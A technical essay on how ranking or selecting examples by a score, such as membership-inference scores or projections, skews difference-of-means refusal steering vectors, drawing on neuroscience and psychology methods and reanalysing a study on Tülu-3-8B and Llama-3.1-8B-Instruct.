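The condition holds for every w when the data are elliptical, meaning that points of equal density form ellipsoids around the mean, as in a Gaussian distribution. If we rescale the space so that the ellipsoids become spheres, the selected inputs are symmetric around the rescaled score direction, so their mean lies on it. Undoing the rescaling turns that direction into Σw.

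Neuroscientists met the same problem decades ago. To find out what a sensory neuron responds to, they present a random stimulus and average the stretches just before each spike. This spike-triggered average is a mean over inputs selected by the neuron's response. If the neuron's firing depends on one projection w of the stimulus, and the stimulus is equally variable in all directions, the average points along w. With correlated Gaussian stimuli, it points along Σw, where Σ is the stimulus covariance. Paninski (2003), in *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques*, worked out how fast the average converges for neurons of this kind. A related method compares the covariance of the selected stimuli with that of all stimuli, which can reveal several relevant directions. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, note that the original form of this method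 is guaranteed to work only for Gaussian stimuli.

Natural sights and sounds do not meet these requirements. *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions* describes them as strongly correlated and spherically asymmetric, meaning that stimuli of equal overall magnitude are not equally probable. Correcting for the correlations does not remove the effect of the asymmetry. *Discriminative Learning of Receptive Fields from Responses to Non-Gaussian Stimulus Ensembles* simulates a neuron responding to uncorrelated stimulus values with a long positive tail. The neuron weighted some moments of the stimulus positively and others negatively, with equal peak strength, but the spike-triggered average scaled the two parts differently. A covariance correction could not fix this because the covariance matrix was already diagonal. Two other estimation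 methods recovered the weights faithfully.

Language-model activations may break the condition in a similar way. If they are sums of features that are mostly inactive, as SAEs assume, their distribution need not be elliptical. Suppose two numbers have standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.6, and a feature then adds 10 to the first number on a random 1% of inputs. If a researcher ranks by the first number, so that w = (1, 0), the formula predicts a turn of 17 degrees at any threshold. The actual turn is 25 degrees when comparing the top and bottom tenths, but only 7 degrees when comparing the top and bottom 1%, because nearly all of the top 1% have the feature and their other variation averages out. Stricter selection therefore reduces the turn, which could not happen with elliptical data. In high-dimensional data the linearity condition holds approximately for most directions, but researchers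 rarely choose w at random, and a direction that picks out one rare, strong feature is a likely exception.

### Weights that read a signal and the pattern it produces

Σw is arguably the better answer anyway. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter, the weights that extract a signal from measurements, from a pattern, which the signal produces in those measurements. The paper shows that for a single signal the pattern is proportional to Σw, the same vector that top-minus-bottom selection recovers.

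Their simplest example has two measurement channels. Channel 1 records the signal of interest plus a distractor such as a heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the distractor. The best way to read the signal is to subtract channel 2 from channel 1, so the weights are (1, −1). The signal appears only in channel 1, so its pattern is (1, 0). The large weight on channel 2 is therefore not evidence that channel 2 contains the signal.

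They also simulated 100 datasets, each with 64 channels containing a signal, a distractor and random noise, and trained classifiers to detect the signal. The weights of a plain logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the signal's true pattern. Penalising large weights raised this to between 0.65 and 0.76, depending on the penalty. Multiplying the weights by Σ gave patterns with a correlation of at least 0.96 for every classifier. These patterns also varied much less between datasets than the weights did, because the weights depend heavily on the noise they cancel.

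The weights are therefore suited to reading the signal from an activation, which is what a refusal detector has to do. The pattern describes how activations differ, on average, when the signal is stronger. This is closer to what we need for steering, because adding the weights (1, −1) in the heartbeat example would also change the second channel, where the signal never appears.

Some experimental evidence favours the pattern for steering. Im and Li found that the mean difference was more accurate than classifier weights on all seven behaviours they tested, including refusal, by 8 to 44 percentage points. The largest gap was on questions about self-awareness, where the mean difference scored 80% and the classifier weights 36%. The difference in direction may not explain the whole gap. In their illustrative example, the classifier's vector pointed roughly the right way but was much too short.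 They chose the dose for each method from the same few values, up to 3, so some classifier vectors may have been too weak at every dose tried.

The objection holds only if the score measures the target property well. Suppose the first entry of an activation is refusal plus length, and the second is length alone, where refusal has variance 1, length has variance 4 and the two are independent. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers refusal perfectly, and Σw is proportional to (1, 0), the true pattern of refusal. A probe with weights (1, −0.5) cancels only half of the length. Its output still correlates with refusal at 0.71, but Σw is now proportional to (3, 2), which is 34 degrees from the true pattern, so steering with it would change length as well as refusal. Haufe and colleagues warn that in brain recordings, too, any noise left in the extracted signal shows up in its pattern. They suggest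 checking how accurately the signal predicts the condition of interest before interpreting the pattern.

Even a perfect score gives a pattern specific to the pool. If refused requests in the pool are shorter than answered ones, the pattern for refusal includes shortness, and we cannot tell from the data alone whether that link comes from the model or from how the pool was assembled. The same probe would give different patterns on chat logs and web text, because Σ differs between them.

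### Undoing the turn

Since selection multiplies w by Σ, multiplying the recovered vector by the inverse Σ⁻¹ gives w again, up to its length. This correction is useful when the score comes from another source, such as a likelihood or another model's rating, and the researcher suspects that the score depends on the activation through a single unknown projection. The correction recovers that projection if the linearity condition holds. A researcher who ranked by w·h already knows w and doesn't need the correction.

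Multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ is the right correction for building a detector but the wrong one for steering, where it would turn a pattern back into reading weights. The inverse is also hard to estimate. A model may have 4,096 numbers in each activation, and a covariance matrix estimated from 500 examples then has no inverse. Estimating it from 10,000 examples makes inversion possible but unreliable. Even if the true variance were 1 in every direction, the estimated variances along the principal axes would range from about 0.13 to 2.7, and the inverse would magnify some directions about twenty times as much as others purely because of sampling noise. A common remedy is to add a constant to the diagonal of Σ before inverting it. The result is close to the fully corrected vector when the constant is small and close to the uncorrected vector when it is very large, so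 the choice of constant partly determines the direction.

### Selecting within labelled poles

Most steering vectors start from labelled poles, and the score only decides which members of each pole to keep. Let v be the difference between the full poles' means, and let Δ₊ and Δ₋ be the distances, as vectors, by which selection moves the mean of the refused and the answered pole. The new vector is

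v′ = (refused mean + Δ₊) − (answered mean + Δ₋) = v + Δ₊ − Δ₋.

Equal shifts in the two poles' means cancel, however large they are. For example, if the score favours short requests to the same extent in both poles, both means move towards the activations of short requests, and the difference between the means stays the same. If the shifts are unequal, v′ contains the difference between the shifts.

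Suppose the means of the full poles differ by v = (3, 0), measured in standard deviations within a pole, and the second coordinate is a nuisance, such as how formulaic the request is. Among refused requests, the score has a correlation of 0.5 with the nuisance and 0 with the first coordinate. Among answered requests, it has no correlation with either. Keeping the top 10% of each pole moves the refused mean by 0.5 × 1.755 = 0.88 along the second axis and leaves the answered mean in place. The vector becomes (3, 0.88), which is about 16 degrees from v. Unlike the turn to Σw, this turn grows as selection gets stricter, from 10 degrees for the top third to 24 degrees for the top 1%.

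Many weak correlations can turn the recovered direction as much as one strong correlation. If the score has a correlation of only 0.1 with each of 25 independent nuisance axes, the combined shift has length √25 × 0.1 × 1.755 = 0.88, the same as before, so the direction turns by the same amount. A researcher who checked the axes one by one might dismiss every correlation as negligible.

Selection seems likely to shift the two poles unequally whenever the score depends on the response. A likelihood score that ranks stock apologies highly among refusals may rank recipes and definitions highly among answers. Selecting in only one pole is an extreme case, because the other pole has no shift to cancel the first.

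Shifts can also differ because selection is stricter in one pole. Bodin and colleagues rank all their examples together and split the selected ones into poles afterwards. If the poles are equal numbers of refused and answered requests, and refused requests score one standard deviation higher on average, the top 10% of the combined ranking contains about 17% of the refused requests but under 3% of the answered ones. Even if the score correlates with the nuisance at 0.5 in both poles, the answered mean moves further along the nuisance, and a vector that started as (3, 0) turns by 8 degrees. Ranking each pole separately and keeping the same fraction of each would prevent this.

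Selection can make a pole's mean more accurate and still make the vector less accurate. Bodin and colleagues prove, for each pole separately, that selection brings the pole's mean closer to its mean in the fine-tuning data. They show the same reduction in bias for the vector only when both poles have the same share of fine-tuning data and selection works equally well in both. Suppose that half of each pole comes from outside the fine-tuning data, and that the mean activation of these examples differs by (0, 4) from that of the others. Each pole's mean is then off by (0, 2), and the two errors cancel in the vector. Now suppose that selection keeps 80% of the fine-tuning examples and 10% of the others among refusals, but does not distinguish the two sources among answers. The error falls to (0, 0.44) in the refused pole and remains (0, 2) in the answered pole. A vector that should be (3, 0)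 becomes (3, −1.56), a turn of 27 degrees.

Some turns of this size don't matter in practice. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors for the same behaviour built from seven types of prompt pointed in distinct directions but performed similarly well. The vector (3, 0.88) would still be misleading as a description of refusal, though, because its second number came entirely from the score.

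### Circular selection

In circular selection, a researcher ranks inputs by their projection on a direction and then uses the selected inputs to estimate or test that same direction. For example, a researcher with a rough refusal vector might collect the requests that project most and least strongly on it, hoping the difference between the two groups will give a cleaner refusal vector.

This procedure appears to succeed from any starting direction, even when there is nothing to find. In a pool of purely Gaussian activations with variance 1 in every direction and no groups or concepts, the top tenth along any direction u averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, and the bottom tenth averages 1.755 below it. Their means are therefore 3.5 standard deviations apart, and the two sets do not overlap along u. Since Σu equals u in such a pool, the difference between their means also points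 along u, apart from sampling noise.

Neuroscientists had a long argument about a related error. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the data to choose voxels (small volumes of brain) that responded differently between conditions, then trained a classifier on half of the scanning runs and tested it on the other half. The classifier seemed to identify both the kind of object and the kind of judgement with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy was just as high when they replaced the brain data with random Gaussian numbers. The test runs had already helped to choose the voxels, so splitting the data afterwards did not make the test independent. Once they chose voxels from separate data, accuracy on the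 random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, but accuracy for the kind of object stayed significantly above chance, at about 75%.

They also reviewed 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, and found at least one analysis of this sort in 42% of them. The distortion can be small and may not affect a paper's central result, so they did not conclude that the main claims of all these papers were wrong. They recommend selecting with one dataset and analysing another with independent noise, unless the researcher can show that the selection criterion does not affect the result.

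That remedy removes only part of the problem with selected inputs. It does remove the error that comes from fitting a direction to noise. For example, someone might take 1,000 activations that have no structure, each with 4,096 numbers, label half of them "refused" at random, and compute the difference between the two halves' means. Along that direction, the halves are about 4 standard deviations apart because small chance differences across the 4,096 numbers add up. On fresh data with random labels, the average separation is zero.

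The separation from ranking by u, by contrast, replicates on held-out data. If the researcher holds out half of the pool, ranks that half by the same u and compares its top and bottom tenths, they are again 3.5 standard deviations apart. The selected inputs really do differ along u, because that is how they were chosen. Independent data therefore remove the noise part of the error but not the shift. Kriegeskorte and colleagues make a similar distinction between distorted results and accurate results reported selectively, and their remedy addresses only the distortion.

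Brain imaging also differs in that a repeated scan measures the same voxels with new noise, so a voxel that looked responsive by luck will usually look ordinary the second time. In a discussion among five researchers, *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues), Kriegeskorte points out that nobody wants two datasets to be independent in every respect, because then no true effect would replicate. For a single-subject analysis, the measurement noise has to be independent. A language model's scores normally contain no measurement noise. New inputs bring new sampling noise, but if stock phrases score highly, they will fill the top of the new ranking too. A more informative test would use held-out requests drawn at random, with labels that don't depend on the score.

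Circular selection also makes a useful diagnostic uninformative. Braun tested steering on 36 datasets of behaviours and found that it was more reliable where the positive and negative activations were better separated along the steering direction. If the examples were selected by their projection on that direction, the separation will look excellent for any direction. In the structureless pool, the means of the top and bottom tenths are 8.5 within-group standard deviations apart.

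Repeating the selection turns the direction further. If the activations are elliptical, the first round turns u into Σu. Ranking by the new direction and selecting again gives Σ²u, then Σ³u, and so on. This sequence is called power iteration, and mathematicians use it to find the direction in which data vary most. With variances of 9 and 1, a starting direction of (1, 1) becomes (9, 1) after one round and (81, 1) after two, which is less than 1 degree from the first axis. Almost any starting direction would end up there. The vector would settle on the pool's main source of variation, but the researcher might take its stability as a sign that it had converged on refusal. That direction can be poor for steering. In Im and Li's comparison, the direction of greatest variance among the activations gave only 66% accuracy on questions about refusal, far below the mean difference.

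Labels reduce the distortion but do not prevent it. Suppose that refused and answered requests differ on average by v = (3, 0), and that within each group the two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6. To get clear examples, a researcher keeps the 10% of refused requests with the highest projections on v and the 10% of answered requests with the lowest. This shifts the two group means in opposite directions, so the shifts add up instead of cancelling when the researcher subtracts one mean from the other. Each shift has size 1.755 × (1, 0.6), and the resulting vector is about (6.5, 2.1). It is 18 degrees away from v and more than twice as long, so the same steering coefficient would change the activations by more than twice as much.

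## Refusal vectors built from top-ranked examples: a measured case

To improve steering, Bodin and colleagues built refusal vectors from the top of a ranking, then measured how much the vectors' direction changed and how well they steered. A model learns when to refuse from its fine-tuning data, so they expected refused and answered requests from that data, which they call genesis data, to give the best vector. Most developers keep their fine-tuning data private. For such cases, Bodin and colleagues propose ranking public examples by how likely the model is to have trained on them and computing the vector from the top-ranked ones.

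### Scores that estimate whether a model trained on a text

A membership score is a number computed from a model's output that should be higher for texts in the model's training data than for other texts. The simplest is the average log-probability the model assigns to the text's tokens. This score can mislead because some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them.

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a score called Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a text, because a text the model was trained on should contain few very unlikely tokens. The lowest 20% worked best in a small test of values between 10% and 50%, and Bodin and colleagues use the same percentage.

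Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, refined this score by correcting for how predictable each position in the text is. Let ℓ be the log-probability of the token that actually comes next. The model also assigns a probability to every other token that could have come next. Let μ be the average log-probability of a token drawn from this distribution, and σ the standard deviation. The score of the token is

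z = (ℓ − μ)/σ,

and the score of the text is the average of the lowest 20% of these values.

The correction can give different scores to tokens that have the same likelihood. Suppose there are only ten possible tokens, and the actual next token has a probability of 0.2 in each of two texts. In the first text, the other nine tokens have a probability of about 0.09 each, so the actual token is the most likely one, and z is 2.0. In the second, one other token has a probability of 0.72 and the remaining eight have 0.01 each, so z is −0.57. Zhang and colleagues argue that training tends to make each training token a local peak of the model's distribution, so the first text is more likely to be a training text.

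The gap score compares each actual token only with the most likely one. It averages ℓ minus the log-probability of the most likely token over all tokens. The score is zero if every token is the model's most likely one, and negative otherwise. In the two cases above, the gaps are 0 and −1.28. *Gap-K%* (2026) uses a similar gap to detect pre-training data.

Membership scores have performed poorly on pre-training data, the text from which a model first learns. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that the scores barely beat guessing in most settings. They traced apparent successes to other differences between the training texts and the texts used for comparison, such as when people wrote them. *SoK* (2024) examined six datasets from this literature with a classifier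 that used only the words in each text, not the model. In every dataset assembled after a model's release, the supposed training texts differed strongly from the others.

Stronger methods do only slightly better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) trained many reference models for comparison and beat chance, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text outside the training set, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning data may be easier to detect than pre-training data, but it can still score highly because of its style.

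### The theoretical case for selecting

Two propositions from Bodin and colleagues motivate this procedure. Proposition 1 concerns the shortest way across the boundary between refused and answered requests, and it is the reason for wanting fine-tuning data.

Proposition 2 justifies selection by showing how it reduces the bias in a pole's mean. Selection multiplies the bias by the fraction of outside examples kept, divided by the fraction of all examples kept. In the paper's example, these fractions are 10% and 45%, so the bias falls to about 22% of its original size.

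This result assumes that selection preserves the mean activation of each source. If selection shifts those means, the mean of the selected examples can be wrong even when every outside example has been removed.

### Two models and a pool of seven datasets

The experiments used Tülu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama served as a control because no dataset in the pool is known to overlap with its fine-tuning data.

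Three of the seven datasets (WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and most of CoCoNot's refusals) are in Tülu's fine-tuning mixture. The other four are Do-Not-Answer, HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and the CoCoNot refusals that Tülu's developers left out. Bodin and colleagues assigned each example to a pole, refused or answered, based on the response recorded in the dataset. They took at most 1,000 examples per pole from each dataset, which gave a pool of about 5,600 refused requests and 4,600 answered ones. They then kept the 128 highest-scoring examples in each pole, between 2% and 3% of the pool. For comparison, they built vectors from the 128 lowest-scoring examples per pole, from ten random subsets of the same size, and from the whole pool.

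The scores came from the recorded responses, but the activations came from the last token of the request, before any response. The ranking therefore never used the activations that went into the vector. Selection could affect the vector only by favoring the kinds of requests that tend to get high-scoring responses.

To test a vector, Bodin and colleagues scaled it to length one and applied it at a single layer over a range of doses. They used it to reduce refusals on two benchmarks of harmful requests and to increase them on three benchmarks of harmless ones, with 100 prompts per benchmark. They counted a prompt as flipped if at least one dose produced a coherent response of the desired kind. Steerability is the share of prompts that flipped, excluding those that already got the desired kind of response without steering, with equal weight given to reducing and increasing refusals. A random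 direction scored 0.18 on Tülu and 0.08 on Llama.

This measure is generous because the dose that works can differ between prompts, while anyone who deploys a vector normally has to choose one dose for all of them. It also depends on a single judge, the language model Gemma 2 27B, which labelled every response. The judge agreed with a separate classifier on 95% of responses to harmful requests, and with a search for stock refusal phrases on 85% of responses to harmless ones. The paper's standard errors do not account for the judge's errors.

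### Steering results

| Examples behind the vector | Steerability on Tülu | Steerability on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Gap score, top 128 per pole | 0.979 | 0.885 |
| Gap score, bottom 128 | 0.973 | 0.937 |
| Min-K%++, top 128 | 0.974 | 0.489 |
| Min-K%++, bottom 128 | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| Average rank over all scores, top 128 | 0.979 | 0.837 |
| Average rank over all scores, bottom 128 | 0.959 | 0.933 |
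| Random 128 (mean of ten subsets) | 0.966 | 0.943 |
| Whole pool | 0.973 | 0.950 |

On Tülu, the top-ranked sets scored between 0.974 and 0.979, slightly above the random average of 0.966 but within the ten random subsets' range of 0.949 to 0.981. In a prompt-by-prompt comparison, the gap score's advantage over random selection was 0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.029. Top-ranked sets beat bottom-ranked ones for every score tested. But the whole pool, with no selection, scored 0.973, so there was little room for improvement. About half of the pool was Tülu's fine-tuning data, and a pool with only a few percent of such data would be a much harder test of the method.

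On Llama, every top-ranked set scored below the lowest of the ten random subsets (0.929). The Min-K%++ set was the worst, at 0.489 against a random average of 0.943. With this set, the text became repetitive or incoherent before the response flipped for 41% of prompts, compared with 4% for the random subsets. Steering was less effective in both directions. The share of harmless requests that flipped to a refusal fell from 98% to 69%, and the drop on the harmful benchmarks was larger.

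The bottom-ranked sets steered Llama better than the top-ranked ones for all three rankings. A researcher who looked only at top-ranked sets on Tülu would have concluded that selection was harmless or mildly helpful. Comparison with random subsets on a second model shows that the same procedure can fail badly.

### Does it matter whether the model trained on the examples?

Bodin and colleagues also built a separate vector from each dataset, without ranking the examples. On Tülu, vectors from the three datasets in its fine-tuning mixture had an average steerability of 0.96, compared with 0.89 for the other four. On Llama, the averages were 0.91 and 0.82. The advantage was somewhat larger on Llama, which has no known exposure to these three datasets. This suggests that they are simply good sources of contrasting examples.

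CoCoNot allows a closer comparison because Tülu's developers trained on some of its refusals and left out others. A vector built from the included refusals scored 0.924, and one built from the omitted refusals scored 0.928. Both vectors used answered requests from outside Tülu's mixture. When Bodin and colleagues built a version with both poles from the mixture, it scored only 0.658. The results for HH-RLHF are consistent with this. HH-RLHF responses had the lowest average gap score of the seven datasets in both poles, yet the vector built from them scored 0.977 on Tülu, second only to WildGuardMix. Do-Not-Answer responses had gap scores close to the pool average, and their vector was the worst of the seven.

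Using a model's own fine-tuning data could still help. But there is only weak evidence of a benefit beyond the general quality of the datasets, so even a perfect membership score might not have improved the vectors much.

### What the scores ranked

Much of what the score measured was a property of the text. Among refused requests, Tülu's scores separated examples in its fine-tuning mixture from the rest with AUCs between 0.85 and 0.97. Llama's scores separated the same two groups with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.88, even though that separation cannot reflect what Llama trained on. The two models' rankings by the gap score also correlated at 0.69 on refused requests and 0.79 on answered ones.

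Response length, one such property, gave an AUC of 0.81 on refused requests with no model involved. Adding prompt length, how well the response compresses, and whether it opens with a standard refusal raised the AUC to 0.88. When Bodin and colleagues removed the part of each score that these four features could predict, the remainder still separated the groups on Tülu, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.82. On Llama, the AUCs for the remainder ranged from 0.40 to 0.66. The difference between the models suggests that Tülu's scores contained some trace of training.

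That trace nearly disappeared in the fairest comparison, which used only WildGuardMix. This dataset contains examples that Tülu trained on and others that it did not, and the same generator produced all the responses, so the two groups match in source and style. The AUCs were between 0.516 and 0.540, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Style also clearly affected the ranking of a set of refusals that the creators of another dataset had written for steering experiments. Bodin and colleagues included these refusals in the ranking analysis as a contrast but left them out of the pool for selected vectors. They made up 6.5% of the ranked examples, but 17% of the bottom quarter and almost none of the top quarter under Tülu's gap score. Ranking by this score thus favours responses that read like something the model would write. Bodin and colleagues accept this, and describe the scores as a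 way to find examples representative of a model's fine-tuning, not as reliable evidence that the model trained on any particular example.

### How the poles moved

To test the assumption behind Proposition 2, Bodin and colleagues split each pole into thirds by score within each dataset. They compared the vector from the top third of both poles with the vector from the whole dataset, using random thirds as a baseline. If selection preserved the means, the top third would behave like a random third.

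On both models, vectors from the top and bottom thirds differed more from the whole-dataset vector than vectors from random thirds did. Random thirds gave a typical cosine of 0.99 with the whole-dataset vector, or an angle of about 7 degrees. For the top and bottom thirds, average cosines ranged from 0.886 to 0.983 on Tülu and from 0.851 to 0.968 on Llama. The lowest average, 0.851, corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees, after discarding only two thirds of the examples.

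The two poles also moved by different amounts. Each shift below is the mean of the top third minus the mean of the bottom third, in standard deviations along the original refusal direction. A negative shift means the high-scoring examples lie further towards the answered side.

| Model and score | Cosine of top-third vector with whole-dataset vector | Shift of refused pole | Shift of answered pole |
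|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu, compression-adjusted likelihood | 0.962 | +0.61 | −0.11 |
| Tülu, gap | 0.979 | +0.28 | −0.14 |
| Tülu, Min-K%++ | 0.972 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| Llama, gap | 0.951 | −0.37 | −0.17 |
| Llama, Min-K%++ | 0.851 | −1.53 | −0.10 |

The two poles shifted by very different amounts, so the shifts don't cancel in the difference of means. For Min-K%++ on Llama, the refused pole moved by 1.53 standard deviations and the answered pole hardly moved. With Gaussian data, a difference of this size between the top and bottom thirds implies a correlation of about −0.7 between the score and position along the refusal direction. The ranking was therefore strongly related to the quantity the vector was supposed to estimate, but only in the refused pole.

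It is less clear why high-scoring refusals lie so close to the answered requests. One reason may be that examples were sorted into poles by their recorded responses, while the model being steered might have answered some of the requests recorded as refused. Tülu, for example, refused 91% of the refusal prompts at the top of one ranking of WildGuardMix and 80% of those at the bottom. If Min-K%++ gives high scores to refusals whose requests Llama tends to answer, their activations will look like those of answered requests. Bodin and colleagues do not test this explanation on Llama.

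The shifts were still unequal when Bodin and colleagues averaged activations over the response instead of reading them at the end of the request. Min-K%++ moved Llama's refused pole by −1.18 and its answered pole by −0.25.

### Why one selected set failed

Bodin and colleagues conclude that the change in the vector's direction does not alone explain the failure on Llama. The failed vector, built from the Min-K%++ top set, had a cosine of 0.646 with the whole-pool vector, an angle of about 50 degrees. Vectors from the other selected sets on Llama had cosines between 0.822 and 0.918, and those from the random subsets averaged 0.972. But on Tülu, some selected vectors had cosines as low as 0.814, an angle of about 35 degrees, and still steered as well as the random ones.

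This argument is strongest for the vectors from the gap and average-rank sets on Llama, which turned by no more than about 35 degrees but still lost steerability. It is weaker for the Min-K%++ set, because no vector on Tülu turned by 50 degrees. Steering may still work after moderate turns but fail beyond some angle. The direction of the turn presumably matters too, since some directions will affect the model's behaviour more than others.

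#### A contrast between datasets

The selected refused and answered requests came from different mixtures of sources. In the Min-K%++ top set on Llama, WildJailbreak supplied 29 of the 128 refused requests and 74 of the 128 answered ones, while CoCoNot supplied 41 refused requests and only 5 answered ones. Subtracting one group's mean from the other's therefore gives a vector that partly represents the difference between CoCoNot and WildJailbreak. The gap and average-rank sets had a milder imbalance and lost less steerability, which fits the explanation that the imbalance contributed to the loss.

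High-scoring examples also tend to be the most distinctive of their dataset. On Llama, the average cosine similarity between vectors from different datasets was 0.55 to 0.69 for the top thirds and 0.76 to 0.79 for the bottom thirds. Selecting top-scoring examples therefore makes an imbalance of sources more harmful, because those examples carry more of what is peculiar to each source.

However, a difference in sources cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison of thirds took place within each dataset, so both poles always had the same source, and selecting by Min-K%++ still turned Llama's vectors by about 32 degrees on average. Bodin and colleagues report the geometry of those vectors, from which we cannot tell how well they would steer.

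#### Less separation between the poles

The remaining explanation is that selection brought the refused and answered requests closer together. This should matter because, as Braun found, steering is more reliable where the poles are better separated. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a workshop paper with much the same experiments on 36 datasets, measured the separation along the steering vector with the discriminability index

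d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2).

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean projections of the positive and negative examples, and σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances of those projections. A larger d′ means less overlap between the two groups. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and a smaller share of inputs that moved the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

The same was true of a related measure, the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual differences used to compute it. Braun also found that d′ agreed closely with three other measures of separation. All of this evidence comes from one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on multiple-choice questions.

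In Bodin and colleagues' comparison of thirds on Llama, d′ fell from 2.75 for the full poles to 1.99 for the top third by Min-K%++. If the projections are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold halfway between the means would misclassify about 8% of examples in the full poles and 16% in the top third. Selecting by Llama's gap score reduced d′ only to 2.62, and that top set lost much less steerability.

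Using d′ to predict steering is risky here, because selection can itself change d′. On Tülu, selecting by compression-adjusted likelihood raised d′ from 3.29 to 3.57 only because the selected refused examples lay further out. The model and its representation of refusal had not changed. Similarly, the bottom third by Min-K%++ on Llama had a d′ of 3.41, much higher than the full poles, yet the bottom-ranked 128 examples per pole steered slightly worse than random ones. Braun and colleagues compared different behaviours, each with its own dataset, and their correlation need not hold between subsets selected from the same data. Researchers who want to use d′ as a predictor should compute it on examples that the score did not select.

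#### How the explanations fit together

There is also a geometric reason why reduced separation alone cannot explain the failure. Moving one pole's mean straight towards the other shortens the vector without changing its direction. Bodin and colleagues scaled every vector to length one before steering, so shortening alone would have had no effect.

The published lengths and cosines can be used to split the failed vector into a part along the whole-pool vector and a part at right angles to it. On Llama, before scaling, the whole-pool vector had a length of 3.59. The vector from the Min-K%++ top set had a length of 2.95, with 1.90 along the whole-pool vector and 2.25 at right angles to it. For the random subsets, the part at right angles was typically about 0.9. Selection had therefore shortened the part along the whole-pool vector by nearly half and made the part at right angles more than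 twice as large as sampling noise alone would.

Both changes contributed to the turn. The added sideways component alone would have turned the vector by 32 degrees, which is within the range that steered well on Tülu. Because the original component also shrank, the vector turned by 50 degrees. The most plausible account therefore combines the three explanations. The refused pole moved towards the answered pole, which reduced the separation between them, and differences in source and style then made up a larger share of the remaining difference. This account fits the geometry, but no experiment has isolated each part's effect on steering.

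A fairly simple experiment would be to rank examples within each dataset and keep the same number from each dataset in both poles. This would remove the contrast between sources but leave the unequal shifts in place. If steering recovered, the mixture of sources had probably impaired it. Another useful test would be to steer Llama with the examples that Tülu ranked highest. Each model ranked the pool by its own scores, so the top sets contained different examples, and the published comparison cannot separate the effect of the examples from that of the model.

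Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the difference. Braun found that for most of the 36 datasets, vectors built from 100 random pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a vector built from 500 pairs, and vectors built from 150 pairs had a similarity above 0.95. The vectors Bodin and colleagues built from random subsets of 128 examples per pole were similarly stable.

It is unknown how far the result extends beyond this setting. Bodin and colleagues studied one behaviour in English, at one layer and one token position, and computed vectors only as a difference of means. Refusal is also unusually convenient to study, because safety datasets already contain both refused and answered requests. For a trait such as sycophancy or wordiness, a researcher may have to write the contrasting examples, and a membership score would then rank texts the model almost certainly never trained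 on.

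## When selecting or weighting by a score helps

Selecting by a score is more likely to work when the score closely tracks the target property. The membership scores that damaged refusal vectors on Llama, and made little difference on Tülu, do not measure refusal.

One clear advantage of extreme examples is that few of them are in the wrong pole. Suppose a researcher ranks requests by a refusal score and puts the top half in one pole and the bottom half in the other. If the score is the target plus an independent error, both Gaussian with equal variance, 25% of the requests end up in the wrong pole. Keeping only the top and bottom 10% cuts this to 5%, and keeping only the top and bottom 1% cuts it to 0.5%.

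Random labelling errors shorten a difference-of-means vector but don't change its direction. If they swap 20% of each pole with the other, the vector shrinks to 60% of its length. The sampling noise doesn't shrink with it, so the researcher needs about 2.8 times as many examples to estimate the direction equally well. Removing mislabelled examples therefore matters most when examples are scarce. It also matters when the errors aren't random, for instance if the refused pole contains many harmless questions about violent films.

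### The extreme groups approach

Psychologists have used extreme examples for over a century. In 1900, Alfred Binet compared the five most intelligent children in a class of 32 with the six least intelligent. In the extreme groups approach, a researcher ranks people on one variable, such as extraversion, keeps the two ends of the ranking, and tests how a second variable relates to the first among those who remain. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) examines the benefits and drawbacks of this method.

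Choosing participants from both extremes of a score gives more statistical power (a better chance of detecting a real relationship) than choosing the same number at random. By one formula, 100 people from the top and bottom quarters give about as much power to detect a weak linear relationship as 186 people chosen at random. With the top and bottom tenths, 100 people give about as much power as 325 chosen at random.

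This gain is only useful if the second measurement takes a lot of time or money. A researcher who has already measured everyone loses information by dropping the middle scorers, and Preacher and colleagues strongly recommend against it. People who build steering vectors often have both measurements already, because running the model to score a request usually yields its activations too. Selecting extremes makes more sense if a person has to label each request or write a response to it.

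The table below shows the trade-off for normally distributed scores. The third column assumes, as before, that target and error have equal variance. The last column gives the size of the random sample, as a percentage of the pool, that would reveal a weak relationship equally well in a regression using the exact scores.

| Kept at each end | Gap between the poles' mean scores (standard deviations) | Examples in the wrong pole | Equivalent random share of the pool |
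|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.60 | 25% | 64% |
| 27% | 2.45 | 13.5% | 81% |
| 10% | 3.51 | 5% | 62% |
| 1% | 5.33 | 0.5% | 14% |

Keeping about 27% of the examples at each end of the score ranking is best for comparing two means, a rule that dates from the 1920s. If the average activation changes linearly with the score, regressing activations on the score across the whole pool gives the same direction as subtracting the bottom mean from the top mean, with less noise.

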